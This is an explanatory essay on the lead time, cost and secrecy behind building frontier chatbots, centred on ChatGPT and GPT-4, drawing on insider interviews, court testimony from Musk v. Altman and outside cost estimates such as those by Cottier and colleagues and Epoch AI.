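# How much time, money and secrecy it takes to build a frontier chatbot

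## What has to be built, and how time, cost and secrecy are counted

A frontier chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and runs on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable or most compute-intensive AI models of its time. The best-known example is ChatGPT. OpenAI, a San Francisco company founded in 2015, released it on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others have since released similar chatbots. ChatGPT appeared with little public warning, and its arrival raised the questions of how much time and money had gone into it and whether companies usually build such systems in secret for long periods.

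Published figures for the time and money it takes to build a frontier chatbot vary widely, but they may all be correct because each counts something different. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*, Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT at OpenAI, discusses a ten-day sprint from the decision to ship to the launch. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) puts the launch about seven years after the company's founding. For GPT-4, the OpenAI model that followed in March 2023, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a cost of $40 million, $90 million or $800 million, depending on what is included. Knowing what the work consists of helps explain what each figure counts.

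### From first experiments to release

Work begins with research, in which developers train many small models to find out which designs, data and training settings are worth using at full size. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (text that other models produce) and train models they never release, all before the final run. Small models also help predict how a large one will perform. OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's programming ability from models that had used at most a thousandth of its computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, notes that such trial runs are often called "derisking runs".

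The company also needs chips and a data centre. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main training stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fast networking connects the servers that hold these chips so that they can work on a single model. Some developers own this equipment, while others rent it. OpenAI, for example, trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A company that rents doesn't have to build a data centre, but at least one outside firm then knows roughly how much computing it is using.

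The next step is pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers gather an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given a passage, it produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Repeating this for billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use. OpenAI, for example, found it tricky to get its 2020 model, GPT-3, to produce exactly what a user wanted.

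Engineers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, while FLOP per second is a measure of speed. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, is 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one would need some 320 years. Ten thousand of them would need twelve days at top speed, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another. Denain and Wu assume that the closely related H800 chip achieves between 15 and 35 per cent of its top speed in pre-training. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need between five and eleven weeks.

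Post-training teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions, converse, refuse or reason. According to ChatGPT's launch post (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, that scored answers as the trainers would. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, to steer the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, and repeated this process several times. For mathematics and programming, developers now also use a variant that rewards verifiably correct answers and needs no human ranking.

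During post-training, developers measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful or false answers, then train it further and test again until the results satisfy them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that after the model finished training in August 2022, the company evaluated it, tried to provoke bad answers and improved it, all during the same period.

Product work turns the model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and connections to other software. ChatGPT's chat window began as a research tool rather than as packaging added at the end. According to Kahn, the team wanted people to converse with the model because constant feedback would show where it needed to improve.

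Finally, release can mean a website open to everyone, paid access for other companies' software, or a download of the model's weights. Most later updates do not require a new round of pre-training.

Only a few of these steps have to happen in sequence. A full-size pre-training run cannot start without chips and data, and most post-training needs a base model. Post-training, testing and product work then run in parallel, and research on the next model continues while the current one is being finished. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT. Because of this overlap, adding up the lengths of the stages overstates how long a model takes to build, and a company's spending in a given year covers several models.

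A model can also be deployed internally, meaning that the company developing it uses it, whether or not the public ever gets it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, in which a tool exists but nobody yet relies on it for work. An internally deployed model does real tasks, such as writing the company's code or analysing its experiments. It may have fewer safeguards than the public version and access to systems that no customer could reach. It may also change continuously, since no customers depend on a stable version. A model that the public has not seen may therefore already be in use, and it may never be declared finished.

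### Where the clock starts

Lead time is the time from a stated starting point to public release. The same product can have a lead time of months or years, depending on the starting point chosen.

The longest count starts when the company was founded or first funded. It includes everything the company had to learn, including ideas that failed, as well as work on other systems. OpenAI, for example, built the image generator DALL-E 2 and the programming system Codex before ChatGPT. The founding date is close to useless for an old company such as Google. It also understates the time a start-up needed if its founders learned the trade at a previous employer.

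Counting from the start of the training run gives a closer estimate of the time a rival would need if it already had the chips, the data and a settled design. But where the developer has not disclosed the start date, outsiders have to infer it, and their estimates can be imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, but it puts the length at anywhere from 90 to 165 days.

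The end of pre-training is the most relevant starting point for measuring secrecy. The holding time is the period from then until public release, when the company has the model but the public does not. For ChatGPT, the closest available date to the end of pre-training is early 2022, when OpenAI says the underlying model from the GPT-3.5 series "finished training".

OpenAI also used that phrase about GPT-4 and went on improving the model afterwards, so it evidently does not cover all the later work. The date has probably also become less informative since 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a base model on the day its pre-training ends may be a good deal weaker than the product customers eventually get. A holding time of six months could mean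 that a company kept a finished product to itself, or that it spent six months finishing it.

Turley's ten days fit none of these counts because they start at the decision to ship, when the chatbot already existed and beta testers had tried it. Ten days is a fair measure of how fast OpenAI could launch a product, but a poor guide to how long the product took to make.

### What the bill includes

The narrowest measure of cost covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training in this run but leave out the experiments that led up to it. This measure is useful for estimating what a model would cost someone who already knew what to do. A competitor who can learn from the leaders is partly in that position, and may be able to copy a result for a fraction of what the original developer spent finding it.

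Research compute is a broader measure that covers all computing spent on developing models, including experiments, failed runs and final training runs. It is hard to attribute to one model, because a single experiment may inform several. Cottier and colleagues therefore multiply the computation of a model's final run by an estimated factor. Epoch AI instead compares a company's total for a year with the final runs of the models that came out of it, shifting the window by about a quarter to allow for the delay before release. Press reports on OpenAI's spending separate "training" from "research" compute, but nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line, so Epoch AI adds the two together. Counts in dollars and in FLOP also differ. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

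The widest measure of cost is everything the company has spent to date, including salaries, data, offices, abandoned products and answering users' questions, which becomes a large expense only after a chatbot succeeds. This total is the closest to what investors have had to finance, though the amounts pledged, received and spent can differ. OpenAI's founding donors pledged $1 billion, but Kahn reports that tax records show the nonprofit received only a fraction of it.

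Staff costs do not fit neatly into this scheme. Researchers' salaries and shares are part of the company's spending but not of its computing costs, and an estimate of "development cost" may or may not include them. Cottier and colleagues add them as a separate item but leave out operations staff and data-centre employees.

Whichever of these boundaries is used, an estimate can count either the full purchase price of the chips or an amortised cost. This choice accounts for the widest gap among the GPT-4 figures. Because chips outlast the run that uses them, amortised cost charges the run only for the share of their useful life it consumed. Cottier and colleagues find that the purchase price is usually ten to a hundred times higher for the same training run. Amortised cost is the better guide to a model's economics over time, while purchase cost shows how much capital a developer must find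 before starting, unless it can rent chips.

### Four things a company can keep secret

"Secret", like "cost", can mean several things. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A history of chatbots needs only four categories of what a developer can keep secret: whether a project exists, what resources it uses, how its method works, and how capable the result is.

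The most basic fact a company can keep secret is that a model exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a policy essay from an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, criticises companies for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. But a project can be public knowledge while nearly everything else about it stays private. In January 2023 journalists could write that GPT-4 was in testing and would probably appear that year, but their readers had very little idea of what the model could do.

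Resources mean chips, money, data and people. Method means the design of the model and the recipe for training it, which companies often guard as trade secrets. A company can disclose more about one than the other. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI explained the steps of post-training in some detail and named the cloud it had used, but didn't give the number of chips or the cost. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, because companies must publish accounts to list on a stock market.

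Companies are often most willing to discuss what their models can do, at least once they have something to sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, whereas they tend to disclose tests of their models' capabilities. Companies may even disclose the capabilities of models they have not released. In 2025 it became public that an experimental OpenAI model, unavailable to the public, had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies are most likely to stay silent about capability when a model is deployed only internally, because no outside users can report on it and, as Kwon and Casper point out, information leaves the company only when the company chooses.

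A claim such as "OpenAI built ChatGPT in secret" is therefore too vague to be true or false until the speaker specifies which of the four is meant and whom the secret was kept from. A cloud supplier, a beta tester and a newspaper reader may each know different parts.

### The kinds of evidence

Insiders saw the work first-hand, but they choose where their story starts and often have a stake in how it sounds. Outside cost estimates depend on guesses about chips, hours and prices. Company accounts are more reliable, though they seldom list costs for each model, and lists of contributors don't show how many hours each person worked. Newcomers' speed is hard to interpret because they learn from those ahead of them. Release records omit models that never came out, and papers, contracts and filings are much easier to interpret in hindsight. Studies of detection deal mainly with hypothetical projects.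 Theories and expert judgements can be checked against only a few confirmed cases, because projects that stay secret leave no public record.

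## Insiders' accounts of how ChatGPT and GPT-4 were made

Much of what outsiders know about the making of ChatGPT comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the team that built it. He has told the story to Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, and at greater length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. Colleagues have added details, and OpenAI has published a few dates. Early in 2026, a federal court in California unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) printed extracts. Some of this evidence dates from the time of the events, so it can be used to check what people said later.

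### From the founding to GPT-3.5

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, and for several years language models were only one of its interests. In 2017 Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked Microsoft for enough computing power to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reported that the project needed 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. Microsoft's executives balked at the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Counting development time from 2015 therefore includes large projects that had nothing to do with conversation.

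Some of the early work did carry over. Schulman told Manke that OpenAI published the first paper on a method like ChatGPT's, in which a model learns from human ratings, and that the paper dealt with Atari games and simulated robots. The company's safety team then used the method to summarise text. Schulman joined this research around the time GPT-3 finished training. He told Patel that GPT-2, the previous model, had impressed but not fully convinced him, and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3, which appeared in 2020.

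GPT-3 was hard to use because it continued whatever text it received, so a question might produce more questions. OpenAI therefore trained versions that followed instructions and offered them through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Schulman also worked on WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. After the first version, the team concluded that the next should hold a conversation, because people tend to ask follow-up questions. Google had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, though Schulman thought they were better suited to entertainment than to practical work such as improving code.

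According to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of that model on 14 March 2023, the company had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft. That puts the start at around March 2021. About a year before the announcement, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system, then fixed the bugs it had found. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT, so much of the same engineering served both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

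### The chat project of 2022

GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, and Schulman's team started building a conversational assistant on top of it. He told Patel that they worked on it "for most of the year". Kahn, writing in January 2023, also puts the start in early 2022. Jacob Hilton, one of Schulman's co-authors on WebGPT, says he spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version of WebGPT and handed it to Schulman when he left the company.

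Schulman recalled that an early test group of perhaps 30 or 40 friends and family members liked the chatbot but didn't rave about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to it about. For a while the company tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but it lacked the right data to train them.

GPT-4 finished training in August. Researchers fine-tuned it to follow instructions and sometimes got amazing answers, and in Schulman's words people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team later merged its chat data with the instruction-following data. The chat models were easier to use and better at recognising their own limits. Schulman thinks this was partly because the people who produced the training examples had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, but had found the instruction to complete a text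 helpfully too vague.

Brockman described the decision to release the chatbot as almost a "Hail Mary" and admitted he had doubted it would work. If Turley is right that the decision came ten days before the release, OpenAI made it on about 20 November.

Schulman, Hilton and Kahn all say that work on ChatGPT began many months before those ten days, which contradicts the story that OpenAI built it in two weeks, an easy misreading of the ten-day figure. None of them mentions a technical breakthrough in November. The main change in the last weeks seems to have been the decision to let anyone use the chatbot for free.

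Turley considers the free access important. Lenny Distilled, a collection of podcast quotations, quotes him as saying that he thinks anyone could have built something like ChatGPT, perhaps with a somewhat weaker model, and it would still have taken off. Schulman, who is more guarded, told Patel that an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but only after several rounds of people correcting the model's answers. He said a chat window on top of another model that OpenAI had released shortly before would also have come fairly close, although that model was worse at keeping to the facts. If he is right, much of what made ChatGPT possible was already on sale when it appeared.

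### Why staff called it a research preview

Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that people at OpenAI viewed the launch as a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told him that the chatbot was a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and that the launch was a way to collect feedback on its flaws. Her two-year figure goes back to GPT-3. It is fair for the general technology, but the underlying GPT-3.5 model was less than a year old, and the chat training was newer still.

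GPT-4 also lowered expectations for ChatGPT inside OpenAI. Schulman told Manke that nobody there was very excited about ChatGPT, because the company had already trained a much stronger model.

The label was also useful to Altman, because OpenAI's board did not know that the launch was coming. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, and McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that a third member, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern". According to GeekWire, Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview that used existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the board about this release. Altman therefore had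 a reason to call the launch minor, but Schulman and Agarwal, who did not have to answer to the board, described it in similar terms.

The court documents also cover OpenAI's commercial goals, which the early accounts mostly left out. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in notes at the time that the goal people there cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see this before they invested as much as $10 billion more. Kahn obtained company documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022. If the target applied to that year, OpenAI was on course to miss it by more than $70 million.

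OpenAI was under pressure to sell products in 2022, which the phrase "research preview" does not reflect. But this does not show that it launched ChatGPT to satisfy Microsoft. The chatbot earned nothing at first, and the company told Kahn that the overlap with its fundraising was a coincidence.

### GPT-4: six months or eight

OpenAI has given two figures for its work on GPT-4 before release. Its announcement says it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, or adjusting its behaviour in repeated rounds. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, describes eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Neither figure exactly matches the time between the stated end of training in August and the release on 14 March, which is between six and a half and seven and a half months.

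The two figures probably cover different work. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the company spent about six months after pre-training fine-tuning GPT-4 to make it safer and easier to use. Eight months would reach back to mid-July, slightly before the stated end of training. The longer figure may include earlier safety work, since OpenAI says it worked on safety from the beginning of training, for example by filtering the data. Someone may also have rounded up.

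It is unclear whether OpenAI needed all this time. On one view, it had a working product in August and chose to hold it back. OpenAI lends this some support in the system card, where it says one reason for the eight months was its worry that a race between developers would lower safety standards. It had also recruited forecasters, who predicted that a further six months of delay would reduce this risk.

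The opposing view is that GPT-4 was not fit for release in August. Schulman told Patel that it gave some amazing answers but was "clearly also pretty unreliable", often made things up, and occasionally produced unhinged output. Later training measurably reduced these problems. OpenAI reported that the released GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. On TruthfulQA, a test that pairs true statements with tempting falsehoods, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after post-training it did much better. Training on human feedback did not improve the model's exam results, so the ability behind the scores that impressed the public in March was already present in August, even if it was hard to use.

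The evidence suggests that most of the wait went on work the model needed. Lowe's six months leave at most six weeks unaccounted for. Some of the work could not have happened before 30 November, when the public first got access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users. And if OpenAI had mainly wanted to slow the race, it would have had good reason to take the forecasters' further six months, but it did not.

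There are two reasons to be cautious about this account of the delay. A model can always be improved, so a company waiting for some other reason would probably have kept improving it and could have described the wait the same way. And OpenAI was willing to release ChatGPT with known flaws and let the public help find more, so it could have done the same with a rough GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. How much of the delay was a choice therefore depends on how rough a product one thinks is acceptable. We also can't tell from the records how much time went to safety and how much to usefulness, because Lowe describes the same fine-tuning as serving both.

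GPT-4 was only partly secret during those months. Toner testified that the board saw a demonstration in the summer of 2022. Heath also quotes a draft chapter of a book by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, which describes a "hush-hush" demonstration for senior Microsoft staff at Bill Gates's house on 24 August. In an early case of internal deployment, OpenAI's employees used the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming before its public release. Kahn writes that outsiders had known for at least a year that a model called GPT-4 was being developed.

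OpenAI kept the resources and the method secret even after the release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how OpenAI assembled the data, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told Kahn that competition was the main reason.

### What OpenAI had raised and spent

At first OpenAI relied on donations and discounted computing. Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 describes a deal in which Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. Altman then negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years.

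The large sums came from Microsoft. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. GeekWire reports that the first $1 billion was 85 per cent of what the partners in OpenAI's new for-profit arm had contributed, which implies a total of about $1.2 billion. Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in March 2021, but the public did not learn of it until January 2023. By the time ChatGPT appeared, investors had committed about $3 billion, though OpenAI may not have received or spent all of it. A further $10 billion from Microsoft followed in January 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion.

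Microsoft was preparing to make that last $10 billion investment as early as April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's launch, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Nadella also testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Microsoft therefore bore part of the burden of building ChatGPT and GPT-4.

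The best early source on spending is the set of documents that Kahn obtained. For 2022, OpenAI projected a bill of about $416 million for computing and data. Staff would cost another $89 million or so, and its remaining operating costs would come to about $39 million. Computing and data made up about three quarters of the total. Kahn gives the net loss as $544.5 million before employee stock options, which is almost exactly the sum of the three expenses, with no revenue deducted. Either OpenAI had already subtracted revenue from one of the items, or the true loss was nearer $515 million.

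These figures are projections, not audited accounts. They cover everything the company did that year, not just ChatGPT, including GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the service it sold to other companies. The amortised estimates for GPT-4, $40 million and $90 million, are a tenth and a fifth of the year's bill for computing and data. ChatGPT was open to the public for only the last month of 2022, so most of the cost of answering its users falls in 2023.

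### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly all the interviews took place after ChatGPT had succeeded, when everyone knew which of the company's many projects had mattered. Hindsight can distort such accounts in small ways. Nadella's draft, written in 2023, calls the August 2022 demonstration a preview of "ChatGPT powered by GPT-4", but the ChatGPT released that November ran on GPT-3.5. Someone had probably applied the famous name to an earlier event.

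The speakers also have a stake in how these events are told. Describing ChatGPT as a modest experiment makes OpenAI look less reckless, and saying that GPT-4 waited eight months for safety work makes it look careful. The evidence from the lawsuit leans the other way, since Musk's lawyers selected many of the exhibits to support his case. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that one of the board's grievances was a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without review by a joint safety board. This suggests OpenAI was less careful, but Heath's extract gives no date for the test, so it may not be good evidence about the months before March 2023.

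Testimony under oath did not settle which insiders were reliable. Murati testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Local News Matters reported that Musk and Brockman gave the court different accounts of how OpenAI recruited Sutskever. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those decisions do not show whose memory of 2022 is more accurate.

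There are also few witnesses. Both Schulman interviews rely on his memory, and the ten-day figure comes only from Turley. The accounts are more reliable on dates than on motives. Schulman and OpenAI both say GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, and Toner, who later voted to dismiss Altman and had no reason to help him, remembers a demonstration that summer. The early-2022 start of the chat project has similar support. Explanations of why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did, or why it waited with GPT-4, come mostly from people with an interest in defending those decisions.

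### ChatGPT's lead time

With these dates, ChatGPT's lead time can be anything from ten days to seven years:

| Starting point | Date | Time until 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding and first donations | December 2015 | 7 years |
| Microsoft's first investment | July 2019 | 3 years 4 months |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2 to 3 years |
| Start of work on the new training system | About March 2021 | 20 months |
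| End of GPT-3.5's training and start of the chat project | Early 2022 | 8 to 11 months |
| Decision to ship | About 20 November 2022 | 10 days |

The accounts say when GPT-3.5's training run ended but not when it began. If the run lasted a few months, the lead time from its start was about a year. The twenty months since work began on the training system seem the most informative measure of how long a well-funded laboratory needed once it knew roughly what it wanted to build, though they leave out what the staff had learned from GPT-3.

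ChatGPT was released eight to eleven months after GPT-3.5 finished training, a longer wait than GPT-4's six and a half to seven and a half months. This is surprising, because OpenAI claims a long period of safety work for GPT-4. But nobody in these accounts says that OpenAI held ChatGPT back on purpose. The team spent those months developing it, while testers were unenthusiastic, the company tried expert chatbots instead, and people turned their attention to GPT-4.

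## Cost estimates built from chips, hours and prices

OpenAI has never published what it spent on training GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and its spending projections for 2022 cover the whole company. Outsiders therefore estimate the cost of a single model from the amount of computation its training needed, the speed of the chips and the price of using them. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but the inputs are harder to get because, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes, developers often don't report them straightforwardly.

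### From text to dollars

The calculation starts with the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Engineers measure size in parameters, which are mostly the weights that training adjusts, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights. This gives the first formula:

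training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second formula turns compute into chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The last step is a multiplication:

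cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The price can be the market rent for a chip or an estimate of what an hour's use costs its owner. An estimator who knows the number of chips and the length of the run better than the amount of computation can skip the first two formulas and multiply chips by hours.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 worked through

*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) cites unofficial reports that GPT-4 has between 1 trillion and 1.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that the model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. With 1.8 trillion parameters, the first formula gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both estimate the actual figure at about 2 × 10²⁵, about a seventh of that.

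The estimates probably differ because GPT-4 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count in the formula. The estimates agree if about 260 billion were active, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The estimate starts from a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI probably used Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. At 35 per cent utilisation, one A100 completes about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run needed about 51 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips, which would have taken about 85 days. At $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $51 million and $102 million.

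SemiAnalysis's own estimate of $63 million falls inside that range, as does the figure of over $78 million from Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, which Voronoi reproduces. The agreement between these estimates is only weak support for them, because they rely on largely the same few leaks and assumptions. An error in the reported count of 25,000 chips, for example, would affect every estimate that used it.

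Epoch AI's database puts GPT-3.5's training compute at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's total. On the same assumptions, the run took 6.6 million chip-hours and cost $7 million to $13 million. Ten thousand A100s would have finished it in four weeks. OpenAI hasn't said which chips it used. With the older V100, the run would have needed 16.5 million chip-hours, although each hour would have been cheaper. Either way, the final run cost a small fraction of the $416 million OpenAI expected to spend on computing and data in 2022.

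### Which input matters most

Doubling the compute or the price doubles the cost, and so does halving the utilisation. The input with the widest range of plausible values therefore affects the estimate most. The table compares ranges for recent models from Denain and Wu and from Epoch AI.

| Input | Range | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 to $3 | 2 |
| Utilisation in pre-training | 15 to 35 per cent | 2.3 |
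| Compute for GPT-4o | 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 |
| Compute for GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 |
| Compute for Sora Turbo, a video generator | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 |

When a developer discloses nothing, the amount of compute is by far the largest source of error in a cost estimate. Leaks narrow down that amount for GPT-4 more than for most models, so price and utilisation are about equal sources of the remaining error.

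Utilisation has become harder to guess since GPT-4. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce many answers before it can learn from them, and chips run well below top speed while it does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage in the main text of their article, but 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. An operation costs seven times as much at 5 per cent as at 35 per cent. An estimate that applies pre-training assumptions to a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning will therefore be too low.

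### How Cottier and colleagues estimate costs

The most detailed public study of training costs is the paper by Cottier and colleagues that gave the three GPT-4 figures of $40 million, $90 million and $800 million. It covers models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper's first version, describes a sample of 45 such models. The study estimates their costs in three ways.

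The paper's preferred method is to add amortised hardware cost and electricity. For GPT-4, the calculation starts with the price of an A100 chip, about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and the network between servers adds another 23 per cent, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. Buying 25,000 chips at that price would cost about $770 million, close to the paper's figure of $800 million.

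The paper then assumes that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips arrive. By May 2022, when GPT-4's run probably began, the equipment would have been worth about $17,400 per chip. The run used the equivalent of 5,800 chips for a year, so it accounts for about $33 million of the lost value. Electricity adds a few million dollars. The total is a little below the paper's $40 million, as close as one could expect with rounded inputs.

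On average across the sample, 44 per cent of this cost goes on the AI chips, 29 per cent on the rest of the server, 17 per cent on networking and 9 per cent on energy.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, because large customers usually negotiate discounts from the listed rates. Their estimates are about twice as high on average as those from the first method. They think rental prices overstate the cost of many frontier models, because the developers often own their hardware.

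The third method is meant to capture the full cost of development, and it is applied to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3. It adds the computing used for experiments, estimated at between 0.2 and 3 times that of the final run. The central estimate is that total computing is 2.2 times that of the final run. The evidence for this is thin. Meta's team said the total cost of OPT-175B was roughly twice that of its largest run, while the builders of BLOOM, an open model of similar size, used about 63 per cent of their compute on smaller versions. For GPT-4, including experiments raises the hardware cost to $90 million.

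The third method adds pay for research staff, including company stock. In the latest version of the paper, staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the full cost, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. For both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, AI chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. These percentages imply a full cost for GPT-4 of roughly $140 million to $190 million.

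Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share of cost, at 49 per cent, while hardware makes up just under half. Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs, which cost it less than Nvidia's would. The authors also suspect they have overestimated staff time, which they infer from a very long list of contributors.

### How accurate the estimates are

The paper's error ranges are wide. For models trained on Nvidia chips, the authors are 90 per cent confident that the true amortised cost is between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, so GPT-4's $40 million could be anything from $12 million to $160 million. The range for Google's models is wider, at 0.2 to 5 times, because Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they have no market price. For the fourth-generation TPU, the authors started with a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and an equivalent market price of about $12,100, and chose a figure in between, about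 $5,200.

The researchers could check their methods against only two models whose developers had published both the resources used and the cost. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $700,000, both too low. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's budget was about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $800,000 and the rental estimate of $2 million. Two small models are weak evidence about systems that cost many times more, but they suggest that the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers also warn that their figures may be biased. The estimates leave out data centre buildings and the cost of acquiring data.

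The growth rate is more reliable than the individual costs, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. The latest version of the paper finds that amortised costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The first version found the same rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The rate changes little if the sample contains the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten, or if hardware is assumed to depreciate faster or slower. At this rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

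Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts cost growth higher, at 3.5 times a year. It also reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. The lower figure of 2.4 covers a longer period and includes image and translation systems, which probably explains much of the difference.

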